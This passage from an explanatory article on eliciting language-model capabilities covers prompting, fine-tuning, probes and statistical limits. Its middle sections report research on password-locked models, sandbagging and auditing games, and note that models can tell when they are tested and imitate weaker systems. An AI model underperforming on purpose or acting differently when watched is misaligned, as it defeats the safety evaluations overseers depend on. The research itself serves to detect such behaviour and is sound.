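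The comparison wasn't quite even. BERT-Large had generally trained on many more than 100 examples per task, although some tests supplied only a few hundred. BERT also reads a passage in both directions at once, which helps with classification, while GPT models read from left to right. A tie on these tasks also isn't evidence of how the models compare at writing stories or programs, which BERT was not designed to do. But the result shows that GPT-3's scores on these tasks were not evidence of abilities that only a huge model could have.

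In November 2021, nostalgebraist corrected the claim that nobody knew. A paper published that March had introduced a method called P-tuning. Software normally converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers before the model processes it. P-tuning puts adjustable lists in place of some words, and training changes those lists until correct answers become likely. It can find prompts that nobody could write in words. With this method, GPT models became competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. That is good evidence that GPT models could do more than ordinary prompts had shown. But nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, so the original question about GPT-3 was still open.

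### Does the training reveal a skill or teach it?

Fine-tuning could create the skill it is meant to reveal, just as a year of French lessons can teach someone who knew no French. nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because researchers had obtained the benefits of full fine-tuning by training only a model's bias terms, which are constants that the network adds in its calculations. Changing them mostly strengthens or weakens patterns that the model already recognises. This argument is reasonable for the tasks those researchers tried, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning teaches new skills on other tasks.

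Prompts raise the same difficulty. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, to test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

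For fine-tuning, the equivalent question is how much the model took from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. Before training on each example, the tester records how improbable the model finds the correct answer, in bits. The tester adds up these figures for all *n* examples and subtracts what *n* new questions would cost the fully trained model:

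EDL = Σᵢ [−log₂ Pᵢ₋₁(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)] − *n* × *L*,

where Pᵢ₋₁ is the model's probability after training on the first *i* − 1 examples, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer to question *x*ᵢ, and *L* is the trained model's average cost on new questions.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits after 100 examples. The first model drops to 0.2 bits after its first example. Its total loss is 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 leaves 1.8. The second model improves steadily, with an average loss of about 1.1 bits during training, which leaves 110 − 20 = 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second took fifty times as much information from the examples. The second model was probably learning something new, while the first probably only needed to find out what the task was.

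Donoway and colleagues explain why a single example can be enough. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one solved example shows which kind of reply the tester wants. But one example can't teach a skill with many separate parts. If each example of a task uses one of 50 unrelated facts, chosen at random, it takes about 225 examples on average for every fact to appear. Both cases are deliberately simple models of learning. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to language models, and reports that in many cases a few bits of information from one example were enough to bring a model to a large share of its best performance.

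A fast improvement may also come from learning the format. If the scorer accepts only answers that begin "The answer is", a few examples can raise the score sharply without improving the model's reasoning. The earlier score was then a false negative, but the improvement doesn't show whether the model could answer the questions it still gets wrong. To separate the effect of learning the format from other gains, Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the tokens that contain the answer.

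Besides using few examples, a tester can limit how many parameters the training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as two short sentences. That is enough for a hint about the task, but not for a vocabulary or a body of facts. Closing half the gap is the best case, though, and a tester who sees no improvement from so few parameters learns very little.

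A tester can also train a model on one type of task and test it on another. If algebra examples improve a model's geometry as much as geometry examples do, the training probably didn't teach it geometry. Another check is to give a weaker model the same training. Suppose 20 examples raise a large model's score from 30 to 80 per cent. If they raise a small model's score only from 30 to 35 per cent, the examples probably don't teach the skill. If the small model reaches 75 per cent, either the examples teach the skill or the small model already had it. This check isn't conclusive, because a larger model may learn faster from the same examples.

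### Models built with a known hidden capability

The best way to check whether fine-tuning finds hidden capabilities is to test it on models in which researchers have hidden one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover the good answers without the password. Because the models answered well with the password, the researchers knew that a successful attempt had recovered the capability rather than taught it, and that a failed attempt was a false negative.

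The four hidden abilities were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining faults in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions from many subjects. For the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. This makes sense because a choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits of information, while a worked solution shows the model in detail what kind of answer to write.

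The recovery also spread to other tasks. Training on one branch of mathematics restored the models' ability in the others. Training on programming also helped with mathematics, and vice versa, even when each had its own password. For the multiple-choice questions, the result depended on the subject used for training.

But fine-tuning did not always work. When the training solutions came from Llama-7B, a weaker, error-prone model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but stayed below their own hidden level, however many solutions they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens one of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3, which looked for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning on examples from an earlier Claude. On explaining faults, the models also stayed well below their hidden level when they trained on the reference explanations, probably because these were hard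 to imitate, but came very close to that level when they trained on explanations from the model whose skill had been hidden.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise correct solutions, but no examples of them. It recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and on explaining faults. It did worse on mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64. If one solution in 10,000 is correct, a round has about a 6 per cent chance of containing a correct one.

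Training on a kind of task that the researchers had never locked was not very effective either, which complicates the use of new task types as a control. An improvement that carries over to new task types is good evidence that the model already had the skill, but one that doesn't carry over is only weak evidence that training taught the skill.

These models may be easier to unlock than models whose capabilities are hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each skill thoroughly before hiding it, and the lock depended on a simple condition. In an experiment with very small networks, networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked afterwards.

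Later work has mostly confirmed that fine-tuning is the strongest method. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built more locked models and compared ways to unlock them. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best. Putting solved examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked fairly well. Activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations, did not work. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

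In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) offer an explanation for the failure of steering. They found that changing the relevant activation has no effect on the lock until the change passes a threshold. When they set that activation close to its value in an honest reference, eleven locked models recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the lost performance, as much as with fine-tuning. But the relevant activations differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the poor performance, so a tester who doesn't know the cause would have more trouble finding them.

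*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team prepared five models, two of which had been trained to do badly on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team classified only one model correctly using prompts, transcripts and internal measurements, and two once it could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of the tested task restored the full performance of every model that had been trained to do badly. But some of the ordinary models improved too, so improvement didn't show which ones these were. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, since the original test had probably understated the ordinary models' abilities too.

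In that experiment, examples from tasks where the models had not been underperforming did not help, which agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' result with unlocked tasks. Taylor and colleagues caution that they tested few models and that locked models may be unusually easy to restore. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also says that prompting and further training easily unlocked earlier models, and aims to build more resistant ones.

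A model might also score badly because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues note that leading models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and can adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system's. Developers might also cause underperformance by accident, for example when training meant to remove a dangerous skill only conceals it. The experiments with locked models don't show how often models underperform in these ways, because researchers trained those models to underperform. A model that worked out how to sandbag by itself might be easier to catch if it wrote down its reasoning, or harder if it also resisted the training meant to restore its performance.

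### Comparing the probabilities of answers

A tester can sometimes measure a model's knowledge without asking it for an answer. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), which compares the probabilities a model assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied".

Hu and Levy tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible ending (an archer releases an "arrow" or an "interview"), and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For each task, Hu and Levy measured the models' probabilities directly and also asked the question in three ways. The direct measurement nearly always gave the best result. The less a question resembled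 ordinary next-word prediction, the less the models' answers agreed with the direct measurement. Models also judged grammar better when they saw both sentences together than when they saw each one alone.

A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers to questions as its performance. Solved examples in the prompts might have narrowed the difference between the two, but they used none. They also didn't test chat models, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities for those. OpenAI later stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for another of its models, so outside researchers can rely on this method only with openly available models.

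The candidate answers also have to be comparable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. A correct answer of six tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 and would rank below a one-word wrong answer with a probability of 0.30. Pairs that differ by a single word, such as "has" and "have", largely avoid this problem. For other pairs, testers often compare the average log-probability per token, which would favour the six-token answer here.

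### Information that a probe can find

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many labelled texts, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from them. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about the labels, even if that information never appears in the model's output.

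In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to classify users' requests by whether fulfilling them needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. They trained the probes on 1,600 requests for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 920 new requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time. The models themselves, given the definitions and four solved examples, did so 54 to 69 per cent of the time.

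This gap may overstate the models' hidden knowledge, because the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests while the models had seen only four. The labels also follow conventions that a model may not share. For instance, "Find a hotel" never counts as a request to change anything, even if the user plainly means to book one. Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the requests alone, without using any of the four models, and the best of these reached 86 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe beat the model's own answers by 26 points and the text classifier beat them by 18, so most of the difference could have come from training on the labels.

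A harder set of requests gives better evidence that the probes used more than surface wording. In one request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is already in the request. On such requests, the probes got all three labels right 58 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 39 per cent for the text classifiers. But Choo and colleagues did not report how well the models answered when asked about these requests, so the results can't show that the probes found information missing from the models' answers.

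Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Activations carry a lot of information about the input text, and later layers may ignore much of it. With enough labelled examples, a probe can also learn to combine scattered clues in a way that the model never does. A probe may also detect something other than its target. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, probes meant to detect deception falsely flagged harmless models that the first team had trained to have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

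To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, if altering the activations that a probe classifies as "needs outside information" made a model search the web more often, the model would be using those activations. Choo and colleagues did not run this test but recommend it as the next step. Le and colleagues made such a change in their locked models and performance returned, which is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy alone. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

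### Training a model on its own labels

If no human supplies the answers, fine-tuning can't teach them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method in which a base model labels the training examples itself. It might have to decide whether each solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong. The method looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy for the model to predict from all the others, and which contains few contradictions. It maximises

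*U* = α Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − *I*,

where *I* counts the contradictions and α sets how much weight predictability gets. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be right, for example. Without this rule, the program could make every label easy to predict by calling every solution correct.

The search usually starts with about eight random labels. It then picks one example at a time, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises, and occasionally if *U* falls, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished set. The table shows accuracy on new examples in per cent.

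| Task | Trained on correct or human labels | Trained on own labels | Earlier unsupervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1 (correct) | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Telling true claims from false ones | 92.0 (correct) | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better chat response | 65.5 (human) | 68.0 | 53.0 |

Without examples, the same base models often did no better than guessing, even with a highly optimised prompt. A tester who relied on that prompt would have missed nearly all of this ability. CCS, the earlier method in the last column, trains a probe to give logically consistent verdicts without being told which are right. It did worse, even though the figures are for its best layer and the more favourable reading of its verdicts. One explanation is that many features of a text besides its truth can satisfy simple consistency rules.

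The method can also bring out abilities that people lack. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human volunteers picked the man's post 60 per cent of the time. A model trained on its own labels picked correctly about 80 per cent of the time, as often as a model trained on the correct labels. Training on the volunteers' labels did not bring out the full ability, just as poor solutions did not fully unlock Greenblatt and colleagues' models.

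The results looked so good that Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspected a mistake. They repeated the experiments with the correct labels removed from the files, and one of the researchers reproduced the findings with separate software. But the tests are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in their original training. Recalled answers would count as knowledge already in the model, but would be poor evidence that it can check a new proof or claim.

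The method works only for concepts that are salient to the model, meaning concepts it would readily apply without being told to. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this by asking which of two poems was better and counting whichever poem mentioned the sun as correct. The model's own labels led to results no better than guessing, since nothing in the task pointed to the sun. The test did not measure whether the model can recognise a poem that mentions the sun, which it could presumably do if asked.

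## Deciding when a limitation is real

Unclear prompts, unlucky samples, small budgets and faulty scorers have all hidden real abilities. They are also a ready excuse for anyone who wants to defend a model. After any failed test, the prompt could have been clearer or the fine-tuning longer, and Gwern's maxim includes no rule for when to stop looking.

### Objections to excusing a failure

No experiment can refute the claim that some prompt might work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, and developers usually replace a model long before anyone has tried more than a tiny fraction of them. Because the claim can't be refuted, it is of little use to a reader. A tester can instead report that two engineers wrote 40 prompts over three days, that none raised the score above 5 per cent, and that they expect another search of the same size to fail too.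 A critic can prove that expectation wrong by finding a prompt that works. People who say that a model can do a task should also state their conditions more specifically than "with some prompt".

Occasionally an argument can show that no prompt of a certain kind will work. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) divides a model's work into interpreting the prompt and solving the task. If prompts can't carry enough information to distinguish two tasks, the model will make errors however well it solves tasks. In the paper's example, a patient's pain has a true severity between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. Each report covers a band of severities 0.1 wide, so the best possible guess is the middle of the band. The average squared error of that guess is 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, no matter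 how much data the model has learned from.

The proof depends on the narrow scale. A patient can convey more by writing a paragraph than by picking a number, so the example doesn't show that ordinary prompts can't carry enough information. It does show that when a prompt omits a fact the answer depends on, rewording it won't help unless the new wording adds that fact, and the failure isn't evidence of how well the model solves problems.

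Nostalgebraist raised another objection, that a prompt may succeed because of help from the person who wrote it. The blogger Coagulopath (2023) asked GPT-4 for rhymes for a song line ending in "Samhain", a Celtic festival pronounced roughly "SAH-win". GPT-4 supplied rhymes for "sam-hane". It gave the correct pronunciation when asked, and when Coagulopath told it to think about the pronunciation first, it offered words like "rowing" and "sowing", which are at least closer. That instruction did not contain the pronunciation, but it directed the model to the fact that mattered, and Coagulopath wrote it after seeing what had gone wrong. A search through hundreds of prompts can give a model much more help of this kind.

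Such help should count as one of the conditions. GPT-4 could often use the pronunciation when reminded of it, but that doesn't show whether the model would think of the pronunciation without a reminder. To estimate how much a prompt contributes, a tester can give the same prompt to a weaker model. If the weaker model succeeds too, the prompt probably supplies most of the solution.

A rare success may also be luck. Coagulopath compares it to a lottery ticket, which can make someone a millionaire but can't be relied on to do so. One correct answer in 100 independent tries is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.03 and 5.4 per cent. If blind guessing would be right once in 100 tries, that one answer is no evidence of ability. The tester should work out the guessing rate first, then run the successful prompt again on new questions. Measures such as pass@k need the same precaution.

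Even a success that isn't luck may be too rare to be useful. Coagulopath describes a recurring Twitter exchange in which one person said that GPT-4 couldn't do something and another posted proof that it could. Onlookers concluded that the first person was wrong, although the model had failed under that person's conditions. Coagulopath thinks the real test is how reliably a system does something, and under what circumstances.

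Reporting a success rate along with the conditions it was measured under answers most of this objection, because readers can then apply their own standards to the same figure. A bank can't let a model make payments if it gets one in 100 wrong. A safety tester has to worry about a cyberattack that works once in 100 attempts, because an attacker may be able to try that many times.

### An ordered search

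The checks below are roughly in order of increasing effort. The tester keeps each fix in place for later checks, so the final result shows what the model can do without the known obstacles.

| Step | Result that points to a false negative | Result that points to a real limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the question and the scorer | Experts dispute the stored answer, or the scorer rejects correct ones | Competent people can solve the questions, and they agree with the scorer |
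| 2. Read a random sample of failures | The model answered a different question, refused or ran out of space | The model attempted the right task and went wrong |
| 3. Vary the prompts | Some clear wordings do much better, without giving away the method | All clear wordings do about equally badly |
| 4. Vary the sampling | Correct answers are common among the samples, or have high probabilities | Correct answers are no more common than guessing would make them |
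| 5. Allow written reasoning | The score rises sharply | The written steps contain the same errors |
| 6. Raise the budget | The score is still rising at the limit | The score levels off well below the limit |
| 7. Add tools | The model succeeds with a calculator or code | The model uses the tools properly and still fails |
| 8. Fine-tune | A few examples bring a large gain | Many good examples bring little gain |
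| 9. Confirm on unseen questions | The gains remain | The gains disappear |

Checking the scorer comes first because a faulty scorer would make every later comparison unreliable. Fine-tuning comes late because it can teach a skill as well as reveal it, and a tester needs controls to tell which has happened. A result in the right-hand column is provisional until the later steps are done. For example, a tester who reads fifty genuine but mistaken attempts in step 2 may find in step 5 that the model just didn't have enough room to work out its answers.

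When a model succeeds in step 7, its earlier failures still count. A model that can count letters only by running a program can't count them reliably without one, and the test report should include both facts. Which one matters depends on whether the model's users will give it tools.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the Institute's researchers follow. They set a baseline, choose the type of analysis in advance and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They keep test questions out of the material used for tuning. They also look for obvious failures and fix them, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help, including asking the model to write out its reasoning. The Institute also lists methods beyond the checklist, such as having several copies of a model criticise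 each other's work.

The protocol and the table agree on most of these methods, but they have different aims. The Institute mainly wants to avoid underestimating dangerous capabilities, and it cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Its summary therefore has much more about raising a score than about concluding that a model can't do something. It gives no rule for when to stop trying, which a tester needs in order to report a limitation and should preferably choose before starting.

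The protocol is better than the table in two respects. A pilot study can reveal a broken tool before the tester has spent the whole budget. The Institute's researchers also record negative results, which others need in order to judge how hard they searched. The Institute also suggests matching the elicitation to particular attackers, who differ in skill, expertise and computing power. "A novice with $100 could not get this from the model" is a narrower claim than "the model can't do this", and much easier to test.

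### What a run of failures can establish

If independent tries each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of failures that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 failures in 100 tries, the success rate is probably no higher than about 3 per cent. After 20 failures, as with the car wash, the bound is about 14 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent. The rule also applies to runs of successes, so a user who needs a failure rate below 1 per cent should want to see about 300 successes in a row.

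The bound covers only the prompts, questions and settings that the tester sampled. A tester who tries one prompt 100 times learns nothing about a second prompt. Sampling ten prompts ten times each also takes 100 tries, but it tests only ten prompts. Even if those ten were chosen at random from all the prompts the tester might have written, and none ever worked, up to 26 per cent of such prompts could still work. Repeated runs at temperature zero add almost no information.

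Searching through prompts creates the opposite problem, because the best score is usually too high. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on 100 questions, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 40 per cent on average, purely by chance. The inflation is smaller when the prompts tend to fail on the same questions, but it rarely disappears. The tester should therefore choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. If the tester looks at the second score, revises the prompt and tries again, the second set is no longer an independent test.

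### Equal conditions for people and models

When people do better than a model on the same task, the difference points to a limitation only if both worked under similar conditions. Lakretz and colleagues, as Millière and Rathkopf recount, compared people and models on nested sentences such as "The dogs that the boy that the teachers like feeds are hungry", in which "are" has to agree with "dogs" despite the two nouns in between. People did better, but only they had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen made up for this by giving the models a few solved examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

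A few examples are not quite the same as training with feedback, and they might have led the models to a shortcut, such as making the last verb agree with the first noun. The people could have found the same shortcut during their practice. Either way, the original difference was not good evidence that the models lacked the grammar. Van Duijn and colleagues mention another advantage that people commonly get: researchers use attention checks to exclude inattentive volunteers, which raises the human average. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to exclude responses that ignored the task, which few comparisons do.

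### Parity in GPT-3

Some failures survive several of these checks. One early example involved the parity task, which is to determine whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. The LessWrong forum question *how well can the gpt architecture solve the parity task* received a reply that reported a trial with GPT-3. The tester put spaces between the digits so that the encoding would not merge them into larger tokens. GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line, and it gave the answers 0 and 1 roughly equal probabilities.

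Those probabilities are better evidence than any number of wrong answers. If unlucky sampling had caused the errors, GPT-3 would have given the correct answer a high probability. It did not, so the trial largely rules out sampling. The spaces also make encoding an unlikely cause.

The trial is less convincing on the first step of the procedure. In the forum question, the description calls for an output of 1 when the number of ones is even, but all seven examples follow the opposite rule. The examples agree with one another, so a model that relied only on them would have had a clear task, but a prompt that also included the description would have been contradictory.

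The reply itself suggested having GPT-3 write out a series of steps, and later results with other models support that idea. For example, the largest PaLM model solved nearly all of the Web of Lies puzzles, which are parity problems in words, once it could write out its reasoning. The failure on parity was probably a real limit on what GPT-3 could answer immediately, but a poor guide to what language models could do when they could write out intermediate steps.

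### Errors predicted from training data

A researcher can avoid an endless search for prompts by claiming that one task is harder for a model than another. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, and when the task is rare in the training data.

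One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Bayes' rule says that

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output),

where P(output) is how likely the decoded sentence is as ordinary English. Only one sentence fits a coded message exactly, so P(output) ought not to matter. But a model's sense of what fits is imprecise. Suppose it judges that the correct word fits 19 times better than a similar wrong word, while the wrong word is 50 times likelier in ordinary English. The wrong word then wins by 50 to 19. GPT-4 made an error of exactly this type when it decoded a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons" and wrote "changed" instead.

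When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of likely sentences but only 13 per cent of unlikely ones. The size of the shift mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the internet, but scored below 3 per cent on each of the other 22 shifts. Similarly, three of the five models McCoy and colleagues tested were much worse at writing Pig Latin, the children's language game that turns "main" into "ainmay", when the ending was changed from "ay" to "uv".

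A bad prompt could have lowered all these scores, but it wouldn't easily explain why they came out in the predicted order. McCoy and colleagues also gave the models a spelling test, and the models did well enough that trouble seeing individual letters is an unlikely cause. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning on the ciphers, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better with common shifts and likely sentences. Giving the models solved examples didn't remove the effects either. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the models can't do these tasks, and they report informally that GPT-4 did much better when it could run code.

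Better prompts have since recovered some of the lost performance. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that automatically generates instructions for a task, which helped most on the uncommon shifts. The instructions may have worked by telling the models what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. That step is part of the decoding method, so the gain partly reflects help from the prompt. The results were also uneven, and with a shift of ten, the instructions helped Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but made OpenAI's GPT-4o worse.

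Training models to reason removed more of the difficulty. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did nearly as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. When it had to form a word from the second letter of each word in a list, which almost nobody does, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time.

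Scores that close to 100 per cent can hide a remaining weakness, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On ciphers with unlikely sentences, it again did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. The preview of o1 is now two years old, and the effects may be very different in size in current models. But the prediction held for a model trained in a new way, unlike most limitations reported in 2023.

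### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Changing the rules of a familiar task tests whether a model has learned a general method. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered 11 tasks in this way. One asked for addition in base 9, where 27 + 35 makes 63, because 7 + 5 is one nine and three left over. Others used a version of the programming language Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

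A model might fail such a task only because it overlooked the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a much easier question that depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9 and 29 in ordinary counting, so a model that answers 30 has understood the instruction. Testers could add a similar check to many other experiments to distinguish failure to understand a task from failure to solve it.

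GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions. The models evidently had some general skill but also relied on methods that worked only under the usual rules. Part of the drop may come from the extra work an unfamiliar rule adds. Most people would also be slower and less accurate at adding in base 9, even though they understand addition. All four models date from 2023, before reasoning models existed. Since o1 handled most of McCoy and colleagues' rare tasks well, a current model would probably do much better on many of the altered tasks, but the 2023 scores can't show how much better.

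Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, uses experiments like these to argue more broadly that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks, and that high benchmark scores hide this. One of his examples is a task about stories in which a character holds a false belief. GPT-4 scored zero on two of five versions and nearly 100 per cent on versions that differed only slightly.

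GPT-4's failures on some versions of the test are good evidence against crediting it with a general grasp of false beliefs because it passed others. They are weaker evidence that it lacked the ability in the versions it failed, unless someone had worked through the prompts and the other checks. Fodor's conclusion about language models in general is dated, because he relies mostly on models that came before reasoning training, but his warning about trusting one version of a test still holds.

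### One rule at many lengths

In the October 2026 study *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai tested models newer than GPT-4.1, using their paired wordings on increasingly difficult problems. Each problem gave a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the reworded version changed some of them to equivalents such as "Bob is behind Amy". The lists covered 4 to 1,024 people, with a separate test at 2,048. Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers correctly at every length and in every equivalent wording.

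The main comparison included GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and two Qwen models with reasoning switched off, so failures could have come from a lack of room to reason. A second experiment tested this directly with GPT-5.4. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reasoning effort | Up to 1,024 people: original | Up to 1,024 people: reworded | 2,048 people: original | 2,048 people: reworded |
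|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

With up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4's failures without reasoning were false negatives, because high reasoning effort removed almost all of them. With 2,048 people, the model still got about a third of the reworded questions wrong at high effort, and no answer was cut short, so the limit was real under those conditions. Its cause is uncertain because Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the statements at that length.

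The token budget also affected scores. With reasoning switched on and a budget of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B got at least 99.6 per cent of its finished answers right. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered its score to 87.0 per cent on the original wording and 79.1 per cent on the reworded one.

Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned the small Qwen3.5-9B on correct answers about relations other than "in front of" and "behind". It reached 100 per cent on the relations in its training but stayed near chance on the two left out. A form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and consistent answers raised its accuracy on the original wording from 55.6 to 81.2 per cent. A tester who had tried only the first method would have underestimated the model. The two methods used different data and budgets, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is generally better.

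The strict definition of competence is useful for finding weaknesses but too demanding for judging whether a model is competent. People who understand a rule also make mistakes on very long tasks, as Chan admitted about the Tower of Hanoi. The questions also allow a shortcut, because they always concern the two people at the ends of the line. A single statement that puts Amy in front of anyone is enough to show that she is at the front. Failing therefore doesn't show that a model can't follow a long chain of reasoning. As Jiang and Zhai acknowledge, a limited number of questions can reveal failures but can't prove that a model will succeed on all the others. Their scores by length and wording are more informative than the conclusion that every model failed.

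### One failure from start to finish

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the whole procedure. A workshop wants a model to calculate delivery dates. A tester writes 200 questions such as "What date is 150 working days from Monday 2 March?", each with a list of public holidays. Half the questions involve up to 20 working days and half involve 100 or more. The model has to reply with only a date, and it gets 40 right, or 20 per cent.

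The tester first works through the questions by hand and finds that 20 stored answers, ten in each half, are wrong because they don't account for a holiday. None of the model's 40 correct answers was to one of these questions. The scorer also rejected 14 correct answers because they said "3 April" instead of "April 3". After these faults are fixed, the score is 54 out of 180, or 30 per cent.

Next, the tester reads 50 of the 126 remaining failures, picked at random. Sixteen of the answers are exactly one working day too early, which suggests that the model counts the starting day as day one. The question didn't specify whether it should. The tester writes ten new prompts, five of which state that counting begins on the following day. The model scores between 48 and 52 per cent with those five, and between 28 and 33 per cent with the others. With the best prompt, it answers 84 of the 90 short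 questions correctly but only 10 of the 90 long ones.

Changing the temperature makes no difference on the long questions. When the model answers each question ten times, at least one answer is correct for 55 per cent of them. This is not evidence of hidden skill, because the model's answers are usually within a few days of the right date, and ten random guesses among the ten nearest working days would include the right one 65 per cent of the time.

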